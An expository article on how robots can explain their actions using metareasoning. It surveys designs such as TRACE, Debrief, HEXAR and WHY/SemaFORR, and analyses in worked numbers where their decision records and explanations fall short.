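# How robots can explain their actions from metareasoning

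## What metareasoning is and what it adds to an explanation

Metareasoning is a system's monitoring and control of its own reasoning. A delivery robot that plans a route across a building is reasoning. If it also monitors how well its route planner is working and switches to another planner after two failures, it is metareasoning. Herrmann (2023) calls metareasoning "deciding how to decide" in *Metareasoning for Autonomous Systems*. The book describes a ground robot that recovers from path-planning failures in a similar way and performs its missions better as a result.

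Psychologists have long studied metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which covers memory, perception, learning and reasoning. Metareasoning is the part that concerns reasoning. In people, it includes the first hunch that a problem is solvable, confidence in an answer, and the decision to stop working on the problem (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017). Engineers have been building software counterparts for decades, without much coordination. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) found 36 designs that keep a memory of their own processing, but no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them.

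Most of that work aims to make machines perform better, but it is also relevant to explaining why a robot did what it just did, which anyone working beside one will eventually ask. Part of the answer is the robot's surroundings, such as a shut door or a jar in the way. The robot's reasoning also matters. The choice may have been close, the robot may have had poor odds of succeeding, or it may have acted on the first plan it found because time was short. A robot can report these facts about its reasoning only if some part of it keeps track of them.

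### Three levels and two jobs

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, set out a simple three-level model that later writers have adopted or argued with. The lowest level, the ground level, is the world in which the robot acts. The object level, above it, is the reasoning that takes in percepts from the world and chooses the robot's actions. The meta-level relates to the object level roughly as the object level relates to the world. It receives information about the object level's reasoning, which is called monitoring, and decides how that reasoning should be done, which is called control.

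The standard example of control is a planner that always has some plan ready and improves it the longer it runs. At every moment, the robot can carry out its current plan or keep looking for a better one. More planning delays action, so the meta-level compares the expected improvement in the plan with the expected loss from waiting. The difference is the value of computation. Cox and Raja point out that the robot can make this decision without observing the world, because the decision is about its planning.

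Monitoring can be as simple as keeping a table of statistics on how past methods performed. It can also use a reasoning trace, a stored record of the steps, options and evaluations that led to a decision. Cox and Raja's example is Meta-AQUA, a program that reads stories and tries to explain odd events in them. It keeps a trace of its decisions as it reads. When it fails to explain an event, it searches the trace for the cause of the failure and sets a goal to learn what was missing.

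*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) makes monitoring more exact by writing an expectation about reasoning as a triple (*s*, *a*, *s′*), where *a* is a mental action such as planning, *s* is the system's mental state before it, and *s′* is the state that should follow. For example, if there is a goal in memory before planning, there should be a plan in memory afterwards. The paper illustrates monitoring with an agent that looks after a garden and sprays herbicide on an invasive plant. The spray also kills a protected native plant next to it. The object level should handle this surprise about the world by finding an explanation, but it finds none because the agent's model of spraying omits herbicide's effect on plants in neighbouring spots. A second expectation has then failed, that explaining should yield an explanation, and only the meta-level can detect this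 failure. The agent has to learn what herbicide does to neighbouring plants, because replanting alone would leave its model wrong.

### The robot that kept shutting the refrigerator

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) works through a household example. The Common Model of Cognition is an abstract blueprint for human-like minds, drawn from several existing architectures. It has a working memory that holds the current situation and goals, and long-term memories for facts and for know-how. On each cycle, the model uses its know-how to select one action.

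An instructor tells a one-armed robot to put all the leftovers from the counter into the refrigerator. For each item, the robot opens the refrigerator door, fetches the item, puts it inside and closes the door. When it has stored everything, the instructor says it needs to do better but doesn't mention the door.

This comment enters working memory and, because it is about the robot's performance, triggers a piece of know-how that calls for a review. The robot recalls a trace of what it did from episodic memory, which stores past situations in the order they occurred. It finds that it was repeatedly in exactly the same state of the world, because it closed the door at the end of one store command and immediately opened it for the next. It then imagines a situation in which it has just stored one item and others remain, and it blocks the action of closing the door in that situation. Its ordinary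 learning mechanism keeps the result, so the block will apply in similar situations from then on. The robot then removes the instructor's comment from working memory and resumes its normal activities.

With five dishes on the counter, the robot opens and closes the door five times under the old routine and once under the revised one.

The kitchen is the ground level here, and the choices to open, fetch, place and close belong to the object level. Recalling the trace and spotting the repetition is monitoring, and blocking the closing action is control. A camera on the kitchen ceiling would show the door closing and opening with nothing in between, but the robot's record also shows that the closing belonged to one command and the opening to the next. This explains the waste, because it shows that the robot treated five dishes as five separate jobs.

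Laird and colleagues say that to do this, an architecture needs modules that each report on their own state (for instance, whether a memory search failed or how certain a result is), an episodic memory, and the ability to hold imagined situations while keeping them distinct from the real one. Without that distinction, it would confuse the review with the present. They work through the case only on paper and report no robot that has run it. The robot in their case corrects itself and explains nothing to anyone, but the process provides all the material for an explanation.

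### What the ordinary explanation leaves out

Suppose the instructor had asked, after the first dish, why the robot shut the door. The object level could have supplied the answer "I shut the door because the dish was inside, and shutting the door is the last step in storing something." This answer contains a belief, a goal and a plan, and people explain one another's behaviour in much the same terms. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a project on software agents that explain their behaviour, starts from this overlap, since an agent that derives its actions from beliefs and goals already has the vocabulary that people use.

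How easily a robot can give even this answer depends on how its object level works, and three designs are common. A belief-desire-intention agent stores explicit beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to, and uses these to choose its actions. A behaviour tree is a branching structure of conditions and actions that the robot runs through repeatedly from the top. Each branch returns success, failure or "still running", so another branch can take over when one fails. A Markov decision process models choice under uncertainty using a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Solving it yields a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state to maximise expected total reward. A belief-desire-intention agent can explain an action by citing its stored goals and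 beliefs, but a policy only maps states to actions, so finding the reason for an action takes further work.

A listener can't learn from the ordinary answer in any of these designs whether the decision was close. The refrigerator example leaves out the fact that an open door lets the food warm up. Suppose a robot did weigh this, and gave keeping the cold in a strength of 0.55 and saving time a strength of 0.45. The ordinary answer would mention only the cold. An answer that draws on the comparison might be: "I shut the door to keep the cold in. Leaving it open would have saved time, and that reason was nearly as strong." From this the instructor learns that a small change in priorities would change the behaviour, and which priority to change. This is the beginning of a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" The strengths come from the object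 level, which used them to choose. The meta-level adds to the explanation by keeping them after the choice and comparing them.

Another gap is the robot's chance of success. Many planners already work with probabilities, so the line between levels needs care here. Suppose that storing a glass jar takes three steps and the planner's model gives each a 90% chance of working. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. This figure is object-level because it follows from the model. Suppose the robot also tracks how its predictions turn out, and only 11 of its last 20 grasps of glass jars held. Replacing 0.9 with 0.55 for the grasp lowers the estimate to about 45%. That correction is a judgement about the planner's own model, so it belongs to the meta-level. The robot could then say, "I will probably drop this jar or fail to place it. My planner's estimate is higher,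 but my last twenty grasps of jars went worse than it predicted." A robot's estimate of how well it can do its task is called proficiency self-assessment, and it can come before, during or after the task.

The meta-level is most clearly useful when someone asks about the robot's planning method or how long it deliberated. The object level does the planning, but the plan doesn't include the reason for using that method or for stopping after four seconds. Drawing on the meta-level, the robot could answer, "I stopped looking for a better order to load the shelves because ten more seconds of planning would have saved about two seconds of work."

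Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar (2020), in *Analogy and metareasoning*, built a simulated agent in which one can see where such a reason sits. The agent, which lives in the video game Minecraft, has a stored plan for walking through an open doorway to fetch gold from the next room. The experimenters replace the doorway with a glass wall. A metareasoner compares the agent's scan of its surroundings with the scan on record from when the plan worked, and treats even one differing cell as a discrepancy. It then turns the problem over to a trial-and-error learner, with the conditions for resuming the old plan as the learner's goals. Goel and colleagues wanted an agent that copes with novelty, and theirs does not explain itself. If it did, the honest answer would be something like "I switched to trial and error because the doorway no longer looks the way it did when my plan worked." Neither the planner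 nor the learner contains that sentence. It exists only in the component that chose between them. (Goel and colleagues label the layers a little differently from Cox and Raja, with the planner in a "deliberative" layer of its own between the object level and the metareasoner.)

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, asked what a machine would need to give answers like these on demand. They define "explainable agency" as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They have in mind an agent that takes instructions, works for a long time with little contact, and explains its actions afterwards, as a military robot might in a debriefing. They consider this far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, which is what a recommender system has to do.

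An agent needs four abilities to explain its actions. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one. It must report what it then did, in as much detail as the listener needs, and relate those actions to its goals and inferences. It must explain how any events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and say on request what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done in other circumstances. It must also express all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, whatever its internal format.

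To explain its decisions, Langley and colleagues argue, an agent must represent its choices and the criteria behind them as well as its actions. It needs an episodic memory of what it considered during planning and what happened during execution. It must also be able to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and answer intelligibly. These abilities do not guarantee good explanations, so they want people to judge the answers by rating their clarity and, more objectively, by trying to predict what the agent will do next. In 2017 they knew of no system that met all these requirements.

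The refrigerator robot would do well on hindsight and badly on alternatives. Before the review it never considered leaving the door open, so it has no reason for rejecting that option. The right answer to "why didn't you leave it open?" is "I did not consider it." A robot with no record of its options cannot determine this, and a fluent explainer attached to it could easily give a sensible reason, such as keeping food cold. That would be a post hoc rationalisation, a plausible account made after the act without access to what produced it.

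### Is reading out a record metareasoning?

Langley and colleagues ask the agent for records, reports and answers, but do not ask it to change how it reasons. A program could partly meet their requirements by storing every decision and printing the relevant entries when someone asks, and it is not obvious that such a program reasons about reasoning at all. In *Metareasoning*, the introduction to a book that grew out of their model, Cox and Raja concede that the term has no consensus definition.

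Nolte and colleagues would probably exclude the program. They define a system as metacognitive if it uses a model of itself in its interaction with itself. They observe that software tools for tracing and log analysis also record and diagnose what a program did, but typically from outside and for a human developer, so the results don't feed back to regulate the program. Cox and Raja's model is broader. They list generating explanations for object-level choices as something monitoring may involve, and they allow monitoring and control to be treated independently, so an explainer could qualify through monitoring alone. However, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues expressly distinguish the explanations their own system produces, which are internal diagnoses, from explanations addressed to another agent.

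Others worry that the definition is too broad. In *Review of Metareasoning*, which covers Cox and Raja's book, Ernest Davis points out that the chess machine Deep Thought fits the three levels exactly. Its moves are the ground level, evaluating the tree of possible games is the object level, and deciding which branches to search more deeply is the meta-level. Much of database and compiler design could also fit, though hardly anyone calls it metareasoning. Davis also discusses a robot in the book that expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. One contributor argues that the robot needs a meta-level to avoid mistaking the cupboard for a very small office, but Davis replies that this is ordinary belief updating. He seems right about this case, because the robot is wrong about the building and its reasoning may be sound.

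Researchers also disagree about the levels. Laird and colleagues see no structural boundary between reasoning and metareasoning. In their view, the same machinery does both, and the two differ only in what the contents of working memory are about. *Reflecting After Learning for Understanding* (2019) objects to strict separation because it makes it harder for the meta-level to intervene while the lower levels are running. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, propose bringing explainability and metareasoning together because they share a goal at the meta-level. No experiment supports this proposal, and their own account weighs against it, since they say that meta-level control aims at better decisions while explainability aims at checking that a model behaves as its designers intended.

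The distinction between metareasoning and mere reporting is too coarse for Debrief, an explainer for a simulated fighter pilot described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994). Johnson rejected explanations that list the rules the pilot used, arguing that they contain too much implementation detail and too few reasons. When someone asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief recalls the situation and reruns the pilot's decision procedure on it with sensors and controls disconnected. It then removes features of the situation one at a time and includes in the explanation those whose removal changes the decision. For the weapons decision, this took seven simulated replays. Debrief doesn't meet a strict test of self-regulation, because this process doesn't change how the pilot flies. But it does much more than report, since it experiments on its own decision-making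 and builds a model of it.

We can reasonably say that a robot is metareasoning when it draws conclusions from a record, whether by comparing options, testing variants or judging how far to trust the result, and not when it only recites the record. Metareasoning does not make an explanation true. A plain read-out of a complete record can be faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact produced the action, while an analysis can go wrong in more ways. Johnson ran into one such problem with Debrief, which stores a situation only after the pilot has made its choice, when that choice may already have changed the situation. So before Debrief removes anything from the stored situation, it replays the situation unchanged and checks that the pilot would make the same decision again.

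## Recording the robot's reasoning so that it can be explained

People usually ask a robot for its reasons after it has acted, when the situation has changed. For example, a worker who was in its path may have moved, the planner may have discarded the plans it rejected, and the robot may have corrected the belief it acted on. Any explanation must then be based on what the robot stored and what can be reconstructed from it.

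### What to store at the moment of decision

A complete decision record contains the situation as the robot perceived it, the options it considered, its evaluation of each option, the rule or method it used to choose, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.

The record has to preserve what the robot believed at the time, even if the belief was false. Sridharan and Meadows's *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* gives an example in which someone asks a simulated robot why it believes an encyclopedia is in the study. The robot answers that it first assumed the book was in the library, later observed it in the study, and so inferred that it had been there all along. If the robot had overwritten its first assumption, it could not explain an earlier trip to the library.

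*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a decision framework for robots that work near people. TRACE stores each choice as a "justified action", which consists of the command, the alternatives, the rationale, and the counterfactual conditions, meaning the changes that would have led to a different command. A wider audit record adds the time, the objects the robot detected and the sensor readings behind them, its beliefs with their probabilities, and any difference between what it intended and what it did.

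In Temel's example, a warehouse robot detects a worker and stops. The record contains the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Perceived situation | Worker at 1.5 m, collision risk 0.70 |
| Command | Stop |
| Alternatives | Slow down; continue |
| Rationale | A pedestrian is 1.5 m away and the collision risk is 0.70 |
| Counterfactual conditions | Slow down if the distance were 2.0 m or more; continue if the risk were below 0.2 |
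| Chain of evidence | Laser scan → cluster of points → "pedestrian" → distance → risk → choice of action |

An investigator can follow the chain back to the laser scan and check whether the worker really was 1.5 metres away. The counterfactual conditions also suggest that the robot would have stopped for someone at 1.9 metres.

The four-part definition has no separate place for the score of each alternative, so it can leave out whether the choice was close. The definition also has no field for the decision method. This does no harm in a robot that always decides in the same way, but a robot that switches planners or cuts its planning short should store which method it used, how long the method ran and why it stopped. (MIDCA, an architecture with one cycle for acting and another for monitoring the first, keeps a trace of this kind.)

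Temel tested TRACE on 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse, 100 in each of five scenarios that ranged from a clear path to a forklift on a collision course. The simulation damaged the records at rates Temel chose, for instance by truncating 2% of the rationales and letting 2.5% of the counterfactual conditions time out. Temel reports that 98.1% of decisions were reconstructable, meaning that the log contained the action, the alternatives and the rationale. Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 were not fully reconstructable, which would make the figure 95.4%. The two figures may count different things, since truncation alone would produce roughly the higher one, and truncation and timeouts together roughly the lower one. In either case, the results largely reflect the failure rates Temel chose.

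The reconstructability score also measures only whether the entries exist, so a false rationale gets the same score as a true one. No investigator tried to use the records, and Temel estimated the scores of rival explanation methods without running them.

Storage is the main difficulty. At ten decisions a second and 2 to 5 kilobytes each, Temel calculates that one robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day, and that a fleet of 100,000 robots keeping six months of records would need more than 30 petabytes. Raw sensor data takes even more space. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) cites a typical 0.1 gigabytes a minute for a research robot called HERB, at least thirty times the rate of Temel's records. Temel would keep full records of every decision for 24 hours, then keep them only for flagged decisions and summarize the rest. But if a worker reports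 a near miss three days later and nothing flagged it at the time, the full list of alternatives may be gone.

### Replaying the decision

Debrief, the explainer for a simulated fighter pilot, can keep a much smaller record because it reruns the decision when someone asks about it. For each decision the designers marked as explainable, it stores the decision and what had changed in the pilot's understanding of the situation since the last stored event. It does not store the options, their evaluations or the rules that fired. Johnson reports several hundred of these entries in a typical run, during which more than 6,000 rules fire.

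Debrief gets the rest from replays. It needed seven to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered, such as its known hostile intention. If the simulated pilot acts differently when a fact is removed, Debrief can report the new action as one the pilot might have taken. Here, the pilot might have flown towards the enemy to close the distance. This is in effect one of Temel's counterfactual conditions, worked out on demand, but it doesn't show that the pilot considered that action at the time.

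Replay reduces how much the robot must store but requires more computation when someone asks a question, although Debrief learns from each analysis and needs fewer replays for similar decisions later. Replay also requires the decision procedure the robot originally used. If the robot has since learned something or received a software update, the replay tests a different procedure, so the record should identify the version used.

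Debrief can also miss a reason that depends on something being absent. If a pilot attacked because no friendly aircraft was nearby, the stored state may contain nothing for Debrief to remove. Johnson's remedy is to record an explicit value such as "unknown" wherever information is missing.

Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event when Johnson showed it to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots. He reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, but he does not say how many pilots took part or give any scores. The pilots often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations, for instance by asking why the simulated pilot believed that its rules of engagement allowed an attack. Johnson therefore added a type of question about beliefs.

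### Tracing beliefs through rules

A robot that reasons with explicit rules can answer questions about its beliefs without replay. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes such a design for a Baxter robot that arranges objects on a table. The robot stores its beliefs at each time step, its actions, and its axioms, which are rules about how its surroundings work. One axiom is that the robot cannot pick up an object that lies below another.

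To explain a belief, the robot finds each axiom that could have produced it and checks whether the axiom's conditions were among its beliefs at that step. It then looks for axioms that could have produced those conditions, and continues until no axiom applies, typically when it reaches something it observed directly. This search produces a tree with the belief at the root, and the robot uses one path through the tree as its explanation.

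To answer a question about an action, the robot also has to consider what it did afterwards. Suppose it has to pick up an orange block that has a blue block on top. It picks up the blue block at step 0, puts it down at step 1 and picks up the orange block at step 2. If someone asks about step 0, the robot looks for later actions that would have been impossible at that point. It finds that the blue block would have prevented step 2, and that lifting it removed the obstacle. It therefore answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

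For "why not?" questions, the robot searches for an axiom that forbids the action. If someone asks why it didn't put the blue block on a tennis ball, it answers, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface." The robot has no list of rejected options, so it could give this answer even if its planner never considered the tennis ball. The search also works better for actions that were impossible than for actions that were possible but slower.

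Mota and Sridharan tested the design on 20 arrangements of real objects. They gave the robot five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each plan, 400 questions in all, then compared the facts in each answer with those in an expected answer. When the robot used axioms it had learned from experience, its answers to "why did you do this?" contained 94% of the expected facts, and 94% of the facts it gave were expected. Without those axioms, the figures fell to 65% and 72%. Results were similar for another 400 questions about simulated scenes.

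A missing rule therefore makes the explanation incomplete, even if the record of events is perfect. In one example, the robot could not explain why it believed a white block was on a green can until it had learned the effect of putting one object on another.

The design also discards information about how sure the robot was, because it stores any highly probable observation as a certain fact. The robot's recognition of spatial relations is wrong about 15% of the time, so an answer such as "Because I observed the green can on the white block" may be based on a mistake.

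Sridharan and Meadows add a way to vary how much of such a record the robot reports. They place every explanation on three axes:

- Abstraction is the level of detail at which the robot describes the world. It can report that it moved to the study, or that it moved to cell c4 of the study and picked up a book by its spine.
- Specificity is the range of considerations it includes. A robot that took the longer of two corridors can mention only the crowds in the shorter one, or also its energy level and the need to move safely.
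- Verbosity is how fully it answers. It can describe the last action in a plan, every action, or every action with its preconditions and effects.

These axes affect what the robot should store. It can turn a list of cells into a list of rooms, but it cannot recover the cells from the rooms. But finer detail takes longer to report. Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials in an office with either 4 or 100 cells per room. Moving to the finer grid made the briefest explanations about three times slower to compute and the most detailed ones about 86 times slower, though both were still quick compared with planning. The robot gave a "reasonably accurate" explanation in every trial, meaning one that included most of the objects and attributes in a reference answer. The tests involved no human subjects or physical robot.

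### One central explainer or several specialised ones

Most robots run separate programs for navigation, speech, grasping and other tasks, each with its own data. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes routing all of the system's information through a "Central Executive". This consists of a belief-desire-intention agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer, which stores the sensor information, the resulting beliefs and the plan they triggered. Components may still communicate directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time.

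Their example is a rover that takes radiation readings in a nuclear waste store. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle, so it goes to Waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer already has a record of the sensor reading, the belief that something was in the way, and the change of plan. It can also show a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check it.

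The same design can answer questions about actions the rover has not tried. An inspector might ask, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explainer gives the agent the instruction as a dry run, finds out what stops the plan, and reports that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rover may go. A log of past events might not contain this answer. Dry runs are useful for safety checks before the rover enters the store, but engineers would probably have to modify the agent so that the explainer can trigger its reasoning without moving the rover. Luckcuck and colleagues describe their work as a vision paper and do not report implementing or testing the design.

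They want designers to build explainability in from the start. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) instead adds it to existing robots. It gives each of a robot's modules its own explainer and adds a selector that picks which explainer to use. The explainers use the logs and messages that the modules already produce, so the modules don't need to change. This makes HEXAR easier to adopt, but it can explain only what those modules report.

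Love and colleagues built it on a TIAGo service robot with five modules, each with its own explainer. A language model explains the task planner from the user's instruction, the plan, any errors and the status of each step. Another language-model prompt explains navigation from filtered logs. The module that asks people for help has a causal model, which can work out what change would have led to success. A fixed template explains speech timeouts. For the pizza recommender, they use LIME, which fits a simple model to the recommender's behaviour around a particular decision and ranks the inputs by their influence. The selector first checks whether a step failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it chooses the explainer for the faulty module. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the wording of the question.

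The test covered 20 scenarios, most of which involved failures or poor behaviour, such as a blocked route or a person who refused to help. Each scenario had three versions of the task and three questions, so each method produced 180 explanations. Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with a single language model that received the same logs and parameter values, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

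| Method | Identified the root cause | Included a false fact | Accurate on both counts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One language model reading everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged version usually found the cause but added irrelevant information that made the answer worse. When the robot could not move because it was charging, this version gave the right reason and then invented a fault in the plan. HEXAR's advantage therefore comes largely from leaving the other explainers out, which works only if the selector picks the right one. It did so in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had omitted a trip to the living room, and the selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which had no information about it.

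This is the strongest test of any of these designs, because a real robot produced the recordings and the comparison methods actually ran. However, the judges were three of the co-authors, working independently and without knowing which method had produced each explanation. The 180 explanations came from 60 recorded runs of one robot, and Love and colleagues injected the planning errors by hand. They did not test whether the explanations helped users. HEXAR's planning explainer also receives no rejected plans, so a high score for finding causes of failure does not show that it can explain why the robot preferred one workable plan to another.

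### How recording fails

Records often omit the alternatives to the chosen plan. Among these designs, only TRACE requires the record to list rejected options, and it depends on a planner that exposes its candidates. Ideally, the record would also show whether the planner scored each option as worse, a rule excluded it before scoring, or the planner never generated it. An explainer cannot determine this from the chosen plan alone.

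How a robot stores its knowledge can also limit the answers it can give. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) classifies approaches using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. It places behaviour trees on the second rung, where a robot can explain what it is doing, how and why. The question "Why did I do this instead of that?" belongs to the third rung, because the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The paper places three of the nine example approaches in its table on that rung.

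Neural networks cause a different problem because they leave no readable steps. In the warehouse record, one arrow leads from a cluster of laser points to the label "pedestrian". If a network produced that label, the robot can store the points, the label and the network's confidence, but not a reason. If the robot had mistaken a coat stand for a worker, an investigator could find where in the chain the error occurred, but not why. Saving all the network's internal numbers would make the record more complete but no easier to understand. Methods such as LIME help by building a simpler model of the network, but they only estimate what influenced the network and may be wrong.

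Luckcuck and colleagues would restrict neural networks to narrow jobs such as recognising objects, so that the choice of plan stays readable. This is sensible where practical, but it rules out robots in which a single network turns sensor data almost directly into movement. Such a robot may have no explicit plan or list of options to store. If the network is a language model, it can write reasons for its choice, but they may not match the computation that produced it.

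A robot can record a lot of information that most people cannot use as an explanation. Han and colleagues point out that ordinary software logs are hard to search because they are unstructured and do not link related entries, and that raw sensor data mainly helps developers. In their example, a robot fails to grasp an object because it finds no joint angles that would put its hand in the right place. It should tell an expert, "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", but tell a bystander, "I could not reach the object."

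Han and colleagues propose storing explanations at several levels of detail and linking those that come from the same data, so that a bystander who wants to know more can find the version meant for engineers. Giving the raw logs to a language model is easier, but in HEXAR's comparison, about a third of the explanations from a single model that read all the logs missed the cause or included something false.

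## Explaining a choice by the reasons that competed

A robot that keeps the score of every option it considered can tell a person which reasons favoured its choice and which opposed it. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) presents a program, also called WHY, that does this for a robot travelling through a building with a human companion. The program answers three questions about any move: why the robot made it, how sure the robot is about it, and why the robot didn't do something else. It bases its answers on data from SemaFORR, the program that steers the robot. SemaFORR chooses most moves by adding up scored reasons, so its records include the rejected options and their evaluations, which most robots' records lack.

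### How SemaFORR chooses a move

SemaFORR starts without a map. As the robot travels, it builds a rough model of the building from its sensor readings. The model includes open areas, the doors in and out of them, trails that worked before, and "conveyors", small patches of floor that many trails cross. The robot picks one action at a time, alternating between forward moves of various lengths and turns of various sizes. A forward move of zero metres means waiting.

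Every reason for or against an action has its own small procedure, called an Advisor. Three Advisors are rules that run first, in a fixed order. Victory sends the robot towards its target if nothing is in the way. AvoidWalls vetoes any action that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, and NotOpposite vetoes turning back to the previous orientation. If Victory picks an action, or the vetoes leave only one, the decision is made.

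In all other cases, the surviving actions go to eleven heuristic Advisors. Five are based on common sense. For example, Greedy favours getting close to the target, ElbowRoom favours staying away from obstacles, and Explorer favours unfamiliar places. The other six use the learned model. Among these, Convey favours distant conveyors and Unlikely avoids dead ends. Each Advisor scores each action from 0 to 10, where 10 means the action closely fits the Advisor's reason and 0 means it goes directly against it. SemaFORR adds the scores and takes the action with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

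Decisions made by rule are easy to explain because a single Advisor made the decision. If AvoidWalls has vetoed every forward move, WHY fills in a sentence template: "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward." A decision by total score is harder to explain because as many as eleven reasons contributed to it, and some of them counted against the chosen action.

### Why did you do that?

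Korpan and colleagues illustrate the method with four Advisors and four actions. Action 4 is a forward move of 1.6 metres. The table gives each Advisor's score, followed by a second figure in brackets, which the next paragraph explains.

| Advisor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 (−0.64) | 1 (−0.43) | 1 (−0.43) | 10 (1.49) |
| ElbowRoom | 0 (−1.48) | 8 (0.27) | 9 (0.49) | 10 (0.71) |
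| Convey | 2 (−0.34) | 0 (−0.79) | 10 (1.47) | 2 (−0.34) |
| Explorer | 3 (−0.11) | 10 (1.44) | 1 (−0.55) | 0 (−0.78) |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Action 4 wins with 22 points. To find the reasons worth mentioning, WHY computes a measure that Korpan and colleagues call t-support, which is the Advisor's score for the action minus its average score over all the actions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. Greedy's scores average 3 and have a standard deviation of 4.69, so its t-support for action 4 is (10 − 3) / 4.69, or 1.49. ElbowRoom also gave action 4 the full 10 points, but its scores average 6.75 and have a standard deviation of 4.57, so its t-support is only 0.71. Greedy's t-support is higher because it gave all the other actions low scores, while ElbowRoom scored two of them nearly as high as action 4.

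WHY then turns each t-support into a phrase. A t-support above 1.5 becomes "really want", and one between 0.75 and 1.5 becomes "want". The phrases for opposition mirror these. WHY leaves out every Advisor whose t-support lies between −0.75 and 0.75, because it contributed relatively little. In the example, this removes ElbowRoom and Convey, leaving Greedy in favour and Explorer, at −0.78, against. The robot says that although it doesn't want "to go somewhere I've been", it decided to "move forward a lot because I want to get close to our target".

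The sentence is short and natural, and every part of it comes from scores that the robot used, but it misrepresents the decision. Without ElbowRoom's scores, the totals are 5, 11, 12 and 12. Actions 3 and 4 tie, and SemaFORR would have chosen between them at random. The explanation omits the one extra point from ElbowRoom that decided the choice in favor of action 4.

The two reasons the robot does give would not have produced the move either. Action 2 wins by 11 points to 10 if only the scores of Greedy and Explorer are counted. A companion who relied on the robot's sentence and knew those two Advisors' scores would predict the wrong action.

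The cause is that SemaFORR chooses an action by one rule and WHY explains it by another. SemaFORR adds the Advisors' raw scores, so each Advisor affects the choice between the top two actions by the difference between its scores for them. WHY measures how far an Advisor's score for the winner is from its average score over all the options, in units of the spread of that Advisor's scores. Compared with action 3, the runner-up, action 4 got 9 more points from Greedy and 1 more from ElbowRoom, but 8 fewer from Convey and 1 fewer from Explorer. The robot's explanation mentions Explorer's one-point objection but omits Convey's much larger one.

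Selecting the reasons better would take almost no extra computation. Debrief's test of removing one factor at a time also works on Advisors. Removing Greedy makes action 3 win, and removing ElbowRoom produces the tie. Action 4 still wins if Convey or Explorer is removed. By this test, the robot should say that it wanted to get close to the target and wanted room. The test identifies the two Advisors that mattered here, but it finds no reason when removing any single Advisor would leave the result unchanged.

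The filter also removes every Advisor when only two actions survive the vetoes. An Advisor that scores the two differently always has a t-support of 0.71 for one and −0.71 for the other, whether its scores were 10 and 0 or 6 and 5. Both values fall in the range that the filter removes, which leaves no reason to put after "because". Korpan and colleagues give no rule for this case. It must have been rare in their trials, because the winner's total on the same kind of scale is also 0.71 when two actions remain, and only 2.34% of the heuristic decisions had a value that low.

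### Why not do something else?

WHY answers this question with a contrastive explanation, which compares the robot's choice with the alternative that the person names. The first answer doesn't make this comparison. For each Advisor, WHY subtracts the t-support for the alternative from the t-support for the chosen action, and it reports only differences above 1 or below -1.

Suppose the companion asks, "Why didn't you take action 2?" The differences are 1.92 for Greedy, 0.44 for ElbowRoom, 0.45 for Convey and −2.22 for Explorer. Only those for Greedy and Explorer are large enough to pass. To express how strongly the robot preferred its choice, WHY also compares the two totals on a common scale, described below. The gap of 0.38 falls in the band for "slightly more". The robot replies that it thought about action 2 because this "would let us go somewhere new", but felt slightly more strongly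 about action 4 since it gets them closer to the target.

Together, the reasons in the sentence again favour the action the robot rejected. Greedy preferred action 4 by 9 points, but Explorer preferred action 2 by 10. The robot chose action 4 because ElbowRoom and Convey each favoured it by 2 points, which is below the threshold for inclusion in the sentence. When a robot adds scores, several mild preferences can outweigh a strong one, and a rule that reports only strong preferences will hide this.

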